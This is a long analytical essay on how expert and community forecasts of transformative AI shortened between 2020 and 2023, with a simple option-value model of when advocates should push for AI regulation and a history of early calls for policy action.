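GPT-3 may still have mattered more to Cotra than this list suggests, since it is easier to imagine a language model automating research after seeing one write code. Her 2020 figures were also not a clean pre-GPT-3 baseline, because she had done most of the work by July 2020, after GPT-3 came out. But most of her update came from reconsidering what "transformative" requires, so it is a poor measure of how much evidence the new models provided.

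Readers pointed out that Cotra's new numbers imply an almost 4% chance of transformative AI arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% a year from then until 2050. Cotra answered that the boom in spending could not last, so if it had not produced transformative AI by the 2040s, the chance in each later year would fall. Her answer doesn't seem to explain why the chance would fall so steeply in 2040 itself. She had called the figures volatile, and they look like rounded, intuitive estimates.

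### Irpan, Barnett and Kokotajlo

Alex Irpan made a smaller change earlier, in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020). Irpan, a machine learning researcher who worked mainly on robot control, defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. In 2015 he had put a 10% chance on AGI by 2045 and a 50% chance by 2050. In August 2020 he changed these dates to 2035 and 2045 but left his 90% date at 2070. He said both changes came from "a gut feeling".

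One of his reasons was that he had been too confident. His 2015 forecast put only five years between a 10% and a 50% chance of AGI, and he had been surprised often enough since then to widen that gap. He had also judged future progress by how hard it was to work with the tools of the day, without allowing for better ones.

Another reason was that GPT-3 had learned from ordinary web text that nobody had labelled. Irpan had expected progress to slow because bigger models would need ever more examples labelled by hand, and ten times as many labels takes roughly ten times as many people. GPT-3 weakened this obstacle. He also raised his estimate of compute's share of the progress towards AGI from 50% to 65%. Consumer demand around the world was driving the development of faster chips anyway, whereas new ideas depend on a much smaller group of researchers.

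But Irpan had changed his dates before people began showing what GPT-3 could do, though the demonstrations prompted him to write the post. He also said he disliked forecasts that compare an estimate of the brain's computation with a trend in hardware, so his update did not rest on the kind of argument Cotra was making.

Matthew Barnett changed his mind later. In April 2022 he had offered to bet against people with short timelines, and he had begun to feel that others saw him as "a long AI timelines guy". In December he published *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median of 2047 and a most likely date of about 2035 for the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or something equally significant happens. This is very close to Cotra's definition, since an economy that doubles every two and a half years grows by 32% a year. He did not state his old median, so the size of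 his shift is unknown.

Barnett had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning in which one slip ruins the result. After using several, including ChatGPT, he became persuaded that such reasoning was no harder for them than other things they were already learning to do. He did not think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He had got poor answers from earlier versions of GPT-3, and he now saw that he had been bad at writing prompts. He had also built a forecasting model, which gave a date of 2037, and had come to think that companies might soon spend tens of billions of dollars on training.

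Another of his reasons was that he now expected regulation to delay AGI by 3 to 10 years, down from about 20. This change could account for much of his shift, and it is a judgement about politics rather than about how quickly models improve. He also gave as a reason that he had seen "almost everyone else updating towards shorter timelines", and thought he should move substantially too, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

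Kokotajlo, by contrast, had little need to change his forecast because he already expected AGI early. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026. When a sceptic commenting on Barnett's post complained that no GPT model could yet order him a USB stick online, Kokotajlo replied that he expected this to work by 2024. He added that if 2026 looked roughly like his story, he would then say AGI was very near.

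*The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's February 2020 report that half of OpenAI's staff, in an informal annual vote, thought AGI was likely within 15 years. They voted before GPT-3's release, although they presumably knew more than outsiders about what was coming.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone forecast events and combines their forecasts. Its AGI timelines shortened more than any individual's, and people often cited them as evidence that expected timelines had collapsed. The site had two main questions about AGI, which are easy to confuse.

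Metaculus later called the easier target "weakly general AI". Its rules, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system that could do all of the following:

- pass a fairly easy kind of Turing test, in which a judge talks to the machine and tries to tell it from a person;
- score at least 90% on a test of working out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to;
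- score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be unified enough to explain, for example, its reasoning on an exam question. A machine could have all these abilities and still be unable to do most jobs.

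The harder target was the "first general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, the system had to pass a two-hour Turing test that used text, images and audio, with judges who were trying to expose it as a machine. It also needed expertise in many subjects and, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, enough skill with robots to assemble a car from instructions.

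Anthony (2020) opened the easier question on 18 January 2020, four months before GPT-3. Metaculus opened the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), on 23 August, so that question has no forecasts from before GPT-3 to compare with later ones.

The median for weakly general AI went up and down a good deal:

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
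| Early 2020 | 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |

These readings come from The Decoder, a discussion under a post by Chris Leong (2022), and New Savanna, whose author kept checking Metaculus. Leong's post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, first drew wide attention on the Effective Altruism Forum to the sudden fall of April 2022.

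The size of the shift depends heavily on the starting point. The median moved by 24 years between early 2020 and spring 2023, but only about 20 people had made a forecast at the start, compared with 747 at the end. Between August 2020 and spring 2023 it moved by only six years. The fall in spring 2022 brought the median back to where it had been just after GPT-3, and it became clearly earlier than ever before only that summer.

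In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed the April fall, which came just after the release of PaLM, the Chinchilla paper and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. He was puzzled that these had cut the forecast time remaining by about half, because he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade. He wondered whether the mood had contributed. Many Metaculus forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had announced at the start of the month that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The announcement contained no new argument about dates, but it affected people strongly.

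The group of forecasters had also changed. A reader of Leong's post counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month earlier. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and with that many forecasters, about 18 new forecasts can move the median substantially. So 70 newcomers with short timelines could have brought the date forward even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. Readers cannot tell from the published median how much of the fall happened this way.

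The forecast fell to 2029 in early summer because in May DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could both handle language and play video games. One forecaster said his main doubt had been whether anybody would bother to combine these abilities, since separate systems might manage each task years earlier. After the announcement, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. This was a sensible response to the question, but it has little to do with when machines will be able to do most human work.

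The harder question is less vulnerable to this problem, and its median fell even further. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, it moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) gave a similar account on 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A shift of more than 25 years in one year is remarkable for a target that includes assembling a car. But new forecasters were joining this question too, and the 2057 date may have been as poorly considered as the 2031 one.

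ChatGPT seems to have had a modest immediate effect. Nine days after its release, the median forecast for weakly general AI was October 2027, compared with March 2029 in early July. New Savanna concluded that if ChatGPT had made a difference, it was "not by much".

### Benchmarks, the Persuasion Tournament and surveys

Forecasts of benchmark scores, unlike forecasts of AGI, can be checked before AGI arrives. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the following years. In March 2022, Chinchilla passed the MMLU score that they had expected for June 2023. By mid-2022, models had also done much better than the forecasters expected on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

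This was the benchmark surprise Cotra had in mind. A reader of her update objected that MMLU and MATH accounted for most of it, and that researchers had got both results with fairly simple methods and a great deal of compute. He took this to mean that compute was a major constraint on research, so automating the researchers might speed it up less than Cotra supposed. But the results also fit the view that money was enough to keep progress going, and that view had led people to shorten their timelines in 2020.

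Other forecasters expected AGI much later. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate shorter-term predictions) forecast the date of "advanced AI". The criteria were very similar to those of the harder Metaculus question. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median as 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' as 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. Only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and only nine of the experts specialised in AI.

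The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so its results don't include any reaction to it. But in 2022, after PaLM and Chinchilla, a group of careful forecasters from outside the AI safety community still put the median date for AGI almost four decades away.

The largest body of opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked mainly about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the organisers of the first survey asked for the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and also for its probability by 2026 and by 2036. They asked about 32 narrower milestones in the same way. The median researcher expected machines to handle telephone banking as well as people by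 2022, and to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2023.

AI Impacts found that researchers gave much later dates when asked about machines taking over every occupation rather than every task. Yet a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably do every job. Such a large gap between nearly equivalent questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view, so a small change in the median between surveys means little.

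AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM appeared in that period. It became much earlier only in AI Impacts' late 2023 survey. By then the public campaign for regulation had been under way for months, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known researchers, had announced that they expected advanced AI sooner than before. So the measured shift in the wider profession came too late to have started the campaign. The people whose timelines shortened between 2020 and 2022 were mostly in and around the AI safety community.

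### How independent were these updates?

| Forecaster | Target | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | AI that matches people at 95% of economically valuable work | 2050 (in 2015) | 2045 (August 2020) |
| Cotra | Economic growth ten times faster | About 2050 (2020) | About 2040 (August 2022) |
| Barnett | World output growing by more than 30% in a year | Not stated | 2047 (December 2022) |
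| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passing four tests | 2050 (early 2020) | January 2026 (spring 2023) |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Harder tests, including robotics | Mid-2057 (spring 2022) | October 2031 (spring 2023) |
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | Similar to the harder Metaculus question | No earlier round | 2060 (2022) |
| Persuasion Tournament, experts | The same | No earlier round | 2046 (2022) |

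Several rows may reflect the same evidence, so counting each one separately would be a mistake. If ten people shorten their timelines after reading the PaLM paper, all ten changes rest on one paper. Their agreement is still some evidence, since each could have noticed a flaw that the others missed, but it is much weaker evidence if they were also copying one another.

Forecasters copied one another a fair amount, sometimes quite openly. Barnett gave other people's updates as one of his reasons. The Metaculus forecaster who moved on the news about Gato said that he also deferred somewhat to the community's median, which was made up of forecasts like his. Alexander worried about an "information cascade", in which people in a small group take each other's alarm as evidence and become more alarmed. Kokotajlo had started from Cotra's spreadsheet, and Cotra thanked him for discussions that helped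 persuade her that short training horizons might be enough. She also credited Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same circle, with help on several of her most important reasons.

Cotra was uneasy about how her friends' arguments had affected her, although people normally learn from each other this way and an argument is no worse for coming from a friend. Most of the people she spent time with had short timelines. Over two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short, although she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have called them too short. She admitted that she spent far more time imagining fast AI progress than slow progress. She also saw a pressure in the other direction, since a large change would make her 2020 forecast look unreasonable. She didn't know how to correct for either pressure.

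A reader of her update noticed that people in this community gave very different arguments about timelines but reached similar medians. He found all the arguments weak and thought it "would be very easy for all of us to be wrong simultaneously".

Irpan's update looks the most independent of those in the table. He made it early, for reasons drawn largely from his own field, and he distrusted comparisons with the brain. He also moved his median the least. The superforecasters had weaker ties to the AI safety community and gave the latest date, but their tournament also encouraged agreement. The organisers couldn't wait decades to score the answers, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

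The benchmark results are the best reason to think that the community was responding to more than a change in its own mood. Steinhardt's forecasters had recorded their predictions in advance, and DeepMind's researchers could train a model that exceeded those predictions whatever anyone thought about AGI. The results show that people had underestimated the pace of progress on two tests. To estimate a date for AGI from them, a forecaster still has to decide how relevant such tests are to the work AGI would have to do, and the forecasters in the table had only their own judgement to rely on.

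## How does an earlier expected date change the case for waiting?

An earlier date for transformative AI makes waiting riskier, because a law that takes effect after the technology arrives may be useless. But the people who advised waiting hoped to find a better policy in the meantime, and an earlier date doesn't remove that benefit. Whether waiting is still worthwhile depends on how the added risk compares with what advocates can expect to learn.

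### The option value of waiting

The standard account of when to delay comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop but never restore, when nobody knew how much it was worth left wild. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Waiting has option value because people may learn more before they choose. An OECD text on cost-benefit analysis calls this quasi-option value and explains that it arises when people are uncertain, cannot undo the choice and have an opportunity to learn.

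Suppose a law will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm in each of the next two years, with a 60% chance of good. After the first year, everyone will know which it is.

- If the government passes the law now and can't repeal it, the expected benefit is 2 units a year, or 4 in total.
- If the government waits a year and passes the law only if it turns out to be good, it has a 60% chance of gaining 10 units, which is worth 6.
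- If the government can repeal the law, it can pass it now, expect 2 units in the first year, and keep it only if it is good. That is worth 2 + 6, or 8.

So the government should wait if the law would be permanent, even though passing it now would do good on average. If the law would be easy to repeal, the government should pass it now.

The example assumes that the truth will become known whether or not the government passes the law. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". The assumption is doubtful for a new kind of regulation, since people often find out how a licensing scheme works by running one. If passing the law is the only way to learn about it, waiting a year only loses the first year's expected benefit. Flynn's critic from Washington had this in mind when he recommended making reversible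 mistakes early.

Governments can also act in stages, for example by first asking developers to report large training runs and later requiring a licence for them. According to *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989), some standard conclusions about option value need changing when the choice is not all or nothing.

It is also unclear which choice is irreversible. In Arrow and Fisher's case it was development, so stopping it kept the options open. A government that puts off regulating AI leaves companies free to keep building, and people may be unable to undo the results. Lukas Gloor, a writer on AI risk, argued along these lines in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (May 2023). He favoured limits on the compute that developers may use for the largest training runs. He thought that slowing AI too late would be "irrecoverably bad", whereas slowing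 it too early "might still be fine". Flynn had worried about laws that would be hard to reverse. If both worries are justified, the option value of waiting to regulate has to be weighed against the option value of slowing AI down.

### Which work should come first?

Advocates can also prepare without pushing for any particular law. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, considered which work people should do early to reduce the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He gave one main reason for delay, which he called nearsightedness. A distant threat is hard to see clearly, so early work may address the wrong problem, or one that other people would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

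Other work gains from an early start. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it's better to find out early. Skills and political influence last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer. Early recruits also have more time to bring in others. Some projects have steps that people must finish in order, so adding staff late doesn't help much. Ord was least certain how much this last point matters.

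He thought political influence was especially safe to build early because people can use it for whatever turns out to matter. On this view, advocates should start working towards positions of influence long before they campaign for a specific law. Flynn gave similar career advice three years later.

But Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. In 2022, Cotra shortened her median to about 2040 too, though for transformative AI, and by then 2040 was only 18 years away. With less time left, nearsightedness is less of a problem and growth has fewer years to compound. A movement that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times larger after 25 years, but about six times larger after ten. An earlier date therefore gives people a reason to switch sooner from building influence to using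 it.

### How much better must the policy become?

A simple model can quantify the downside of waiting. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, people who wait give up the benefits of development in the meantime. Advocates in this model want the policy in force before transformative AI arrives, so by waiting they risk being too late.

The model needs five quantities:

- F(t) is the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t.
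- L is the lead time, the number of years between the start of advocacy for a policy and the policy's taking effect.
- w is the number of years advocates wait before they start.
- q0 is the expected value of the policy if they seek it now, supposing it takes effect in time.
- q1 is the same value if they wait first.

Harm counts as negative, so a policy that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 of harm has an expected value of zero.

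If advocates start now, the probability that the policy takes effect in time is 1 − F(now + L). If they wait, it is 1 − F(now + L + w). Waiting is better when

(1 − F(now + L + w)) × q1 > (1 − F(now + L)) × q0

As long as q0 is positive, both sides can be divided by it to show how much the policy must improve:

q1 / q0 > (1 − F(now + L)) / (1 − F(now + L + w))

Cotra's forecasts can illustrate the effect of waiting, although she did not apply them to policy in this way. Suppose advocates in 2022 are considering a policy that would take eight years to achieve. They would get it in 2030 if they started immediately, or in 2036 if they first waited six years.

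| Forecast | Transformative AI by 2030 | By 2036 | Calculation | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 15% | 0.92 / 0.85 | 8% |
| Cotra, 2022 | 15% | 35% | 0.85 / 0.65 | 31% |

On the 2020 forecast, a six-year wait was justified if it led to a policy at least 8% better. By 2022, the policy had to be 31% better. The improvement needed for each year of waiting rose from about 1.3% to 4.6%.

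The 8% chance by 2030 comes from Cotra's model, as Epoch AI reports it, and she thought the model ran too high for early dates. But even if she had put the chance at zero, the improvement needed on her 2020 forecast would have been only 18%. (Both forecasts are now out of date. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, algorithms improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed.)

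The required improvement depends only on the chance that transformative AI arrives between the policy's two possible start dates, 2030 and 2036, given that it hasn't arrived by 2030. That chance was about 8% on the earlier forecast and 24% on the later one. Arrival before 2030 doesn't affect the comparison because the policy would be too late either way. A person's median date is therefore a poor guide to how urgently they should act. Someone who expects transformative AI with 50% probability by 2030 and 60% by 2036 has a much shorter timeline than Cotra had in 2022, yet would need an improvement of only 25%.

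### Which decisions does the shift reverse?

Whether 31% is a demanding requirement depends on how much advocates already know. Suppose a policy will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm if it is in force in time, and that advocates who wait six years will find out which and drop it if it is harmful.

| Chance that the policy helps | Value if sought now (q0) | Value after waiting (q1) | Improvement | Better choice on the 2020 forecast | Better choice on the 2022 forecast |
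|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 200% | Wait | Wait |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 33% | Wait | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 13% | Wait | Seek it now |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 6% | Seek it now | Seek it now |

Cotra's revised forecast changes the decision from waiting to campaigning only for policies that are between about 81% and 93% likely to help. Advocates who were less confident than that should still wait, and those who were more confident should already have been campaigning in 2020.

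Assuming that six years of research will settle the matter is optimistic. If there is only an even chance that it will, the range falls to between about 72% and 88%. If advocates expect to learn nothing, they should immediately seek any policy that is more likely to help than harm, under either forecast. The shorter forecast therefore matters mainly to people who already have a fairly good idea of what to ask for, or who doubt that more research will tell them.

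Seeking the policy now has zero value at 50% and negative value below that. No forecast can make it worth seeking in either case, because an earlier date changes only the chance that the policy takes effect in time. Flynn's question about strict liability was roughly of this kind.

Policies whose value depends on the date, such as Gloor's limits on training compute, are an exception. Companies can increase their compute quickly while they are raising their budgets. Once they reach the most they are willing to spend, further growth has to come mainly from cheaper hardware. If transformative AI needs more compute than companies can buy before that point, letting them reach maximum spending now might make later progress more gradual, so limits could do harm. If it arrives while budgets are still rising, the limits mainly provide more time.

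Someone who shortens their timeline could therefore reasonably change their mind about whether compute limits help or harm. The model doesn't capture this because it holds q0 fixed. But the argument applies only to compute limits.

### Lead times, long waits and late laws

The result depends on the choice of eight and six years. The table below adds two longer waits, using the 47% chance by 2050 from Cotra's 2020 model and the 60% she gave in 2022.

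| Lead time | Wait | Policy takes effect in | Improvement needed, 2020 forecast | Improvement needed, 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6 years | 2030 or 2036 | 8% | 31% |
| 8 years | 20 years | 2030 or 2050 | 74% | 113% |
| 14 years | 14 years | 2036 or 2050 | 60% | 63% |

A 20-year wait was already expensive in 2020. By 2022 the policy would have had to become more than twice as good.

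In the bottom row, the results for the two forecasts are nearly the same. Cotra had moved a lot of probability to the years before 2036, when neither version of such a slow policy would be in force. Her update therefore barely affected this decision, though it made it less likely that either version would take effect in time.

The time a policy takes to achieve can matter as much as the forecast. Cotra's 2022 figures also included a chance of about 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2040. On those numbers, a four-year wait must improve the policy by about 6% to be worthwhile if the policy takes four years to achieve, but by 30% if it takes fourteen. An agency that already has the necessary powers can therefore postpone a rule more safely than governments can postpone a treaty.

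The model also assumes that a policy is worthless if it takes effect after transformative AI arrives. This seems too strict for some policies, such as rules on who may use the most powerful systems. If a late policy keeps half its value, the improvement needed under the 2022 forecast falls from 31% to 12%. But a law may need several years in force before companies change how they work, which has the same effect as a longer lead time.

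### Saving effort for crunch time

In the model so far, learning doesn't speed up as transformative AI gets closer, and lead time is the same whenever advocates start. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI governance researcher, gave reasons to doubt both assumptions in *Slowing AI*. His reasons concern "crunch time", the field's name for the years when people make the most important decisions about transformative AI. He expected more strategic clarity then, partly because people would know better what the critical systems would look like. He also expected governments to be more aware of the risks and already trying to act. New opportunities might open up, and safety researchers would have more powerful models to work with.

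This favours saving money, staff and credibility for those years. In the model, greater clarity raises q1, and a receptive government shortens the lead time. Suppose a government would need eight years to put a policy in place if it started in 2022, but only two if it started in 2028. The policy would take effect in 2030 either way, so waiting six years would have no downside, whatever the forecast.

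Stein-Perlman judged crunch time, the period just before AGI, to be generally more valuable than the years before it, but was unsure how much more, even for particular goals. Many of its advantages depend on people realising that they are in it, and more groups will be trying to influence AI by then.

Gloor replied that crunch time might already have begun. ChatGPT had made politicians willing to listen, and he was more worried that this opportunity would close than hopeful that it would widen, since many measures take time to set up. He agreed that researchers would understand the situation better in a few years, but saw no reason to expect complete clarity before it was too late to use it. He also asked what specific signs people were waiting for. That is hard to answer for anyone saving their effort for crunch time, because they have to recognize when it has arrived, whereas the six-year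 wait in the model ends on a known date.

Even a crunch time that everyone recognised would not last, because better algorithms would continue to make AI more capable even under a perfectly enforced limit on compute. Gloor concluded that governments wanting more time for safety research would have to slow development somewhat before the danger was obvious.

Advocates may not have to choose between acting now and acting later. Stein-Perlman thought that policies that slow dangerous AI today would mostly make similar policies more likely in future. He made an exception for policies that shrink the most advanced laboratories' lead over their competitors. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would let competitors catch up, leaving the leaders less room to slow down later. Raising the price of compute would largely avoid this problem because it would slow all laboratories by roughly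 the same amount.

A badly designed law could also get in the way of a better one. Gloor wanted compute limits almost as soon as possible, but he thought a short wait might be worthwhile if it produced something significantly better than a "sloppy version" that blocked later improvements. He thought people who wanted to delay should have to justify it by expecting a real gain in quality, whereas Flynn had put the burden on those who wanted to act.

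A movement can also divide its work among many people, which a single advocate cannot do. In *Broad Timelines*, a later essay, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates by doing a mix of work. Some can campaign for measures they are already confident about while others do research or build influence for later. A shift to an earlier expected date, like Cotra's, would then be a reason to move some people from preparation to advocacy, starting with the policies that take longest to put in place.

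## Did shorter forecasts lead to calls for policy action before GPT-4?

They mostly did not. Between GPT-3's release in mid-2020 and GPT-4's in March 2023, many people working on AI policy for the sake of the long-term future came to expect AGI sooner, but few publicly asked governments for new laws. Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, still wanted most people to prepare rather than campaign. One person did demand immediate action because of a short forecast, but withdrew the demand within days while keeping the forecast.

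### Muehlhauser's advice in 2021

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, gave his own views in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in July 2021. He had clearly followed the evidence on timelines. In a footnote, he listed the research since 2015 that he had found most informative, including GPT-3, OpenAI's papers on scaling, Cotra's draft report, studies of the semiconductor supply chain and a book by the economist Robin Hanson. He guessed that if crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely last 2 to 15 years and begin between 2025 and 2060, which meant it could be only about four years away.

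Muehlhauser still didn't tell his readers to campaign. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other experienced people in the field, and he reported "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. Anyone unsure about that cannot say whether a limit on training compute would help. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps partly because the field now had more veterans and therefore more opinions.

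The same uncertainty limited Open Philanthropy's spending. Since about 2015 it had struggled to find enough good projects in AI governance, so it mostly paid for research, training and efforts to bring people into the field. It supported advocacy only for the few goals it considered clearly worthwhile, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe and secure.

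Muehlhauser's career advice was close to Flynn's from 2017, except that Muehlhauser told people to aim for crunch time. They should build credibility "over many years of dedicated service" so that they would hold useful positions when it began. He expected the most important decisions to be made by officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by technology companies with a great deal of compute, and perhaps by a few chip firms. This advice suits a crunch time in 2045 much better than one in 2025, when somebody who had started in 2021 would probably still be fairly junior. Muehlhauser acknowledged that many important decisions might come before crunch time, but thought it would be difficult to know in advance which ones.

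He judged that recent research had clarified the strategic picture a little, but not enough to show which goals were robustly good. This is roughly what one would expect, since much of it was about when transformative AI might arrive.

### Karnofsky's call to vigilance

Holden Karnofsky, Muehlhauser's colleague, published a series of essays in 2021 arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in history, largely because of AI. In *Call to Vigilance*, he explained that he couldn't end the series with the usual call to action because there were too many open questions about which actions would help and which would do harm. He described his mood as a mix of urgency and hesitance. He asked readers to do whatever was robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to help later, by learning about AI and policy, changing careers and meeting other people with the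 same concerns. The only immediate step he offered was to fill in a form so that he could find them when a suitable job came up.

He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In 2016 he had already given at least a 10% chance within 20 years, which also means by 2036. His stated near-term forecast had therefore hardly changed, though both 10% figures are lower bounds, so he may have moved more than they show. This makes his case a weaker test of the effect of shorter forecasts than it first seems, and it isn't surprising that his advice hadn't changed much either.

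Karnofsky was still cautious about government action in February 2023, more than two months after ChatGPT came out. In a post about what governments could do, he wrote that he was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved in AI development and regulation. He thought people still knew very little about the situations that would matter most. He also thought governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and he would rather they kept their options open. He feared they would see AI mainly as a contest with other countries and pay too little attention to the possibility that it could endanger everyone.

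In 2017, Flynn had worried about both ignorance and irreversible laws, and a shorter forecast does little to address either. But it could worsen the competition that Karnofsky feared. If advocates persuade a government that AGI is ten years away, the government may decide to build it first.

He did suggest that governments could gather intelligence on how advanced AI was in other countries, hire and train officials who took the most extreme risks seriously, and pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want. They could also prepare for later monitoring and regulation without committing to specific rules. He warned them against premature action, including spending more on making AI more capable.

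### The fire alarm of April 2022

A few days after Google announced PaLM in April 2022, an author on LessWrong decided that there was no time left for this sort of preparation. The post is now titled *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), where "EA" stands for effective altruism. *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted an early version of the post that cited DALL-E 2 as well as PaLM.

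The author thought there was a more than 30% chance that crunch time had already begun, with three to seven years left before AI systems reached extremely dangerous capabilities. A reader quoted a bolder wording, in which AGI was "quite likely" only two to five years away. The author seems to have toned this down while people were still arguing about it.

The author concluded from the forecast that effective altruism's leaders should switch the whole community to advocacy, starting with AI researchers, to get restrictions on the use of compute. The author believed that nobody knew how to build an AI that pursues goals and also lets people turn it off. Once enough experts understood this, the author expected, they would not want anyone to build AI that pursues goals, and governments would listen to them. Asked for details, the author proposed monitoring the chip supply chain to stop anyone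 from assembling compute on the scale of a data centre, educating many experts, and stigmatising this kind of AI work the way people stigmatise biological experiments on humans. The author thought these measures would buy "a decade easily".

Several readers were also alarmed but disagreed with the post's conclusion. One, who spent time around effective altruism's leaders and had found the week's progress upsetting, complained that the post contained no plan. This reader feared the community would use up its influence on a campaign with no real chance of working, but offered to argue for any strategy that looked like it might succeed.

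Another reader feared that if the alarm did work, governments would probably rush through badly designed policy to show they were doing everything they could, with poorly aimed bans and more power for agencies that effective altruists could not influence. The author conceded that this was a real risk.

Others doubted that compute limits were achievable. A reader compared them with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials that inspectors can track. Yet nine countries have deployed nuclear weapons, including at least four that the world had wanted to stop. The author pointed out that almost none of the nine had ever used one, but the reader had already argued that deploying AGI is dangerous whatever its owner intends to do with it. Some people preferred to work with the labs directly, for example by paying them to hire more safety researchers.

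Some readers rejected the forecast. One put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 10%, and another noted that Metaculus forecasts had barely moved, though they moved sharply later that month. A third worried that people in the community had such different timelines that they could not agree on what to do. This reader tentatively suggested that people with long timelines could spend three years working on the projects of people with short timelines, who would then work for them for fifteen years if the world survived.

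The author also asked who had the authority to raise such an alarm and suggested Karnofsky. A reader replied that Karnofsky would have a conflict of interest. Karnofsky had disclosed in an interview that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic and that they held equity in it.

On 10 April the author retracted the call, describing it as "rash and ill-conceived" and without clear goals. The author no longer believed that an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort that was needed, and also doubted that AGI built in this way would rapidly improve itself. But the author stood by the probabilities, so the retraction mostly reflected a changed opinion about whether the campaign would work.

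This evidence comes from only one person, who may have given in to a critical audience. A year later, a reader wrote that the alarm seemed "entirely warranted", even though the proposed plan would not have helped. That is a fair judgment of how fast AI improved, but it does not answer the complaint about the missing plan.

### A reason to leave governments alone

Some people took short timelines as a reason to give up on national legislation. Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance*, from December 2022, compared strategies for AGI arriving before 2030 with strategies for a later arrival. Campos thought there was a 70% chance that national policy would not have strong positive effects if AGI came before 2030. One example he gave of a strong measure was forcing laboratories to isolate their most advanced models from the outside world during training.

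Campos argued that governments are slow. Advocates would first have to shift public opinion, particularly in the United States, which he expected to take more than seven years. If AGI was likely to arrive sooner, they would do better to try to influence the companies building it, which numbered fewer than fifteen. He thought coordinating with national governments was probably the better strategy for people with longer timelines. He also gave a 60% chance that avoiding publicity about AGI risk was more important under short timelines than under long ones. It is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful, so a public campaign might tempt governments to join the race to build it.

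As in the previous section's model, an earlier AGI date gives no reason to hurry if the policy would come too late either way. Campos and the fire-alarm post both took short timelines seriously but disagreed about whether a campaign could succeed quickly.

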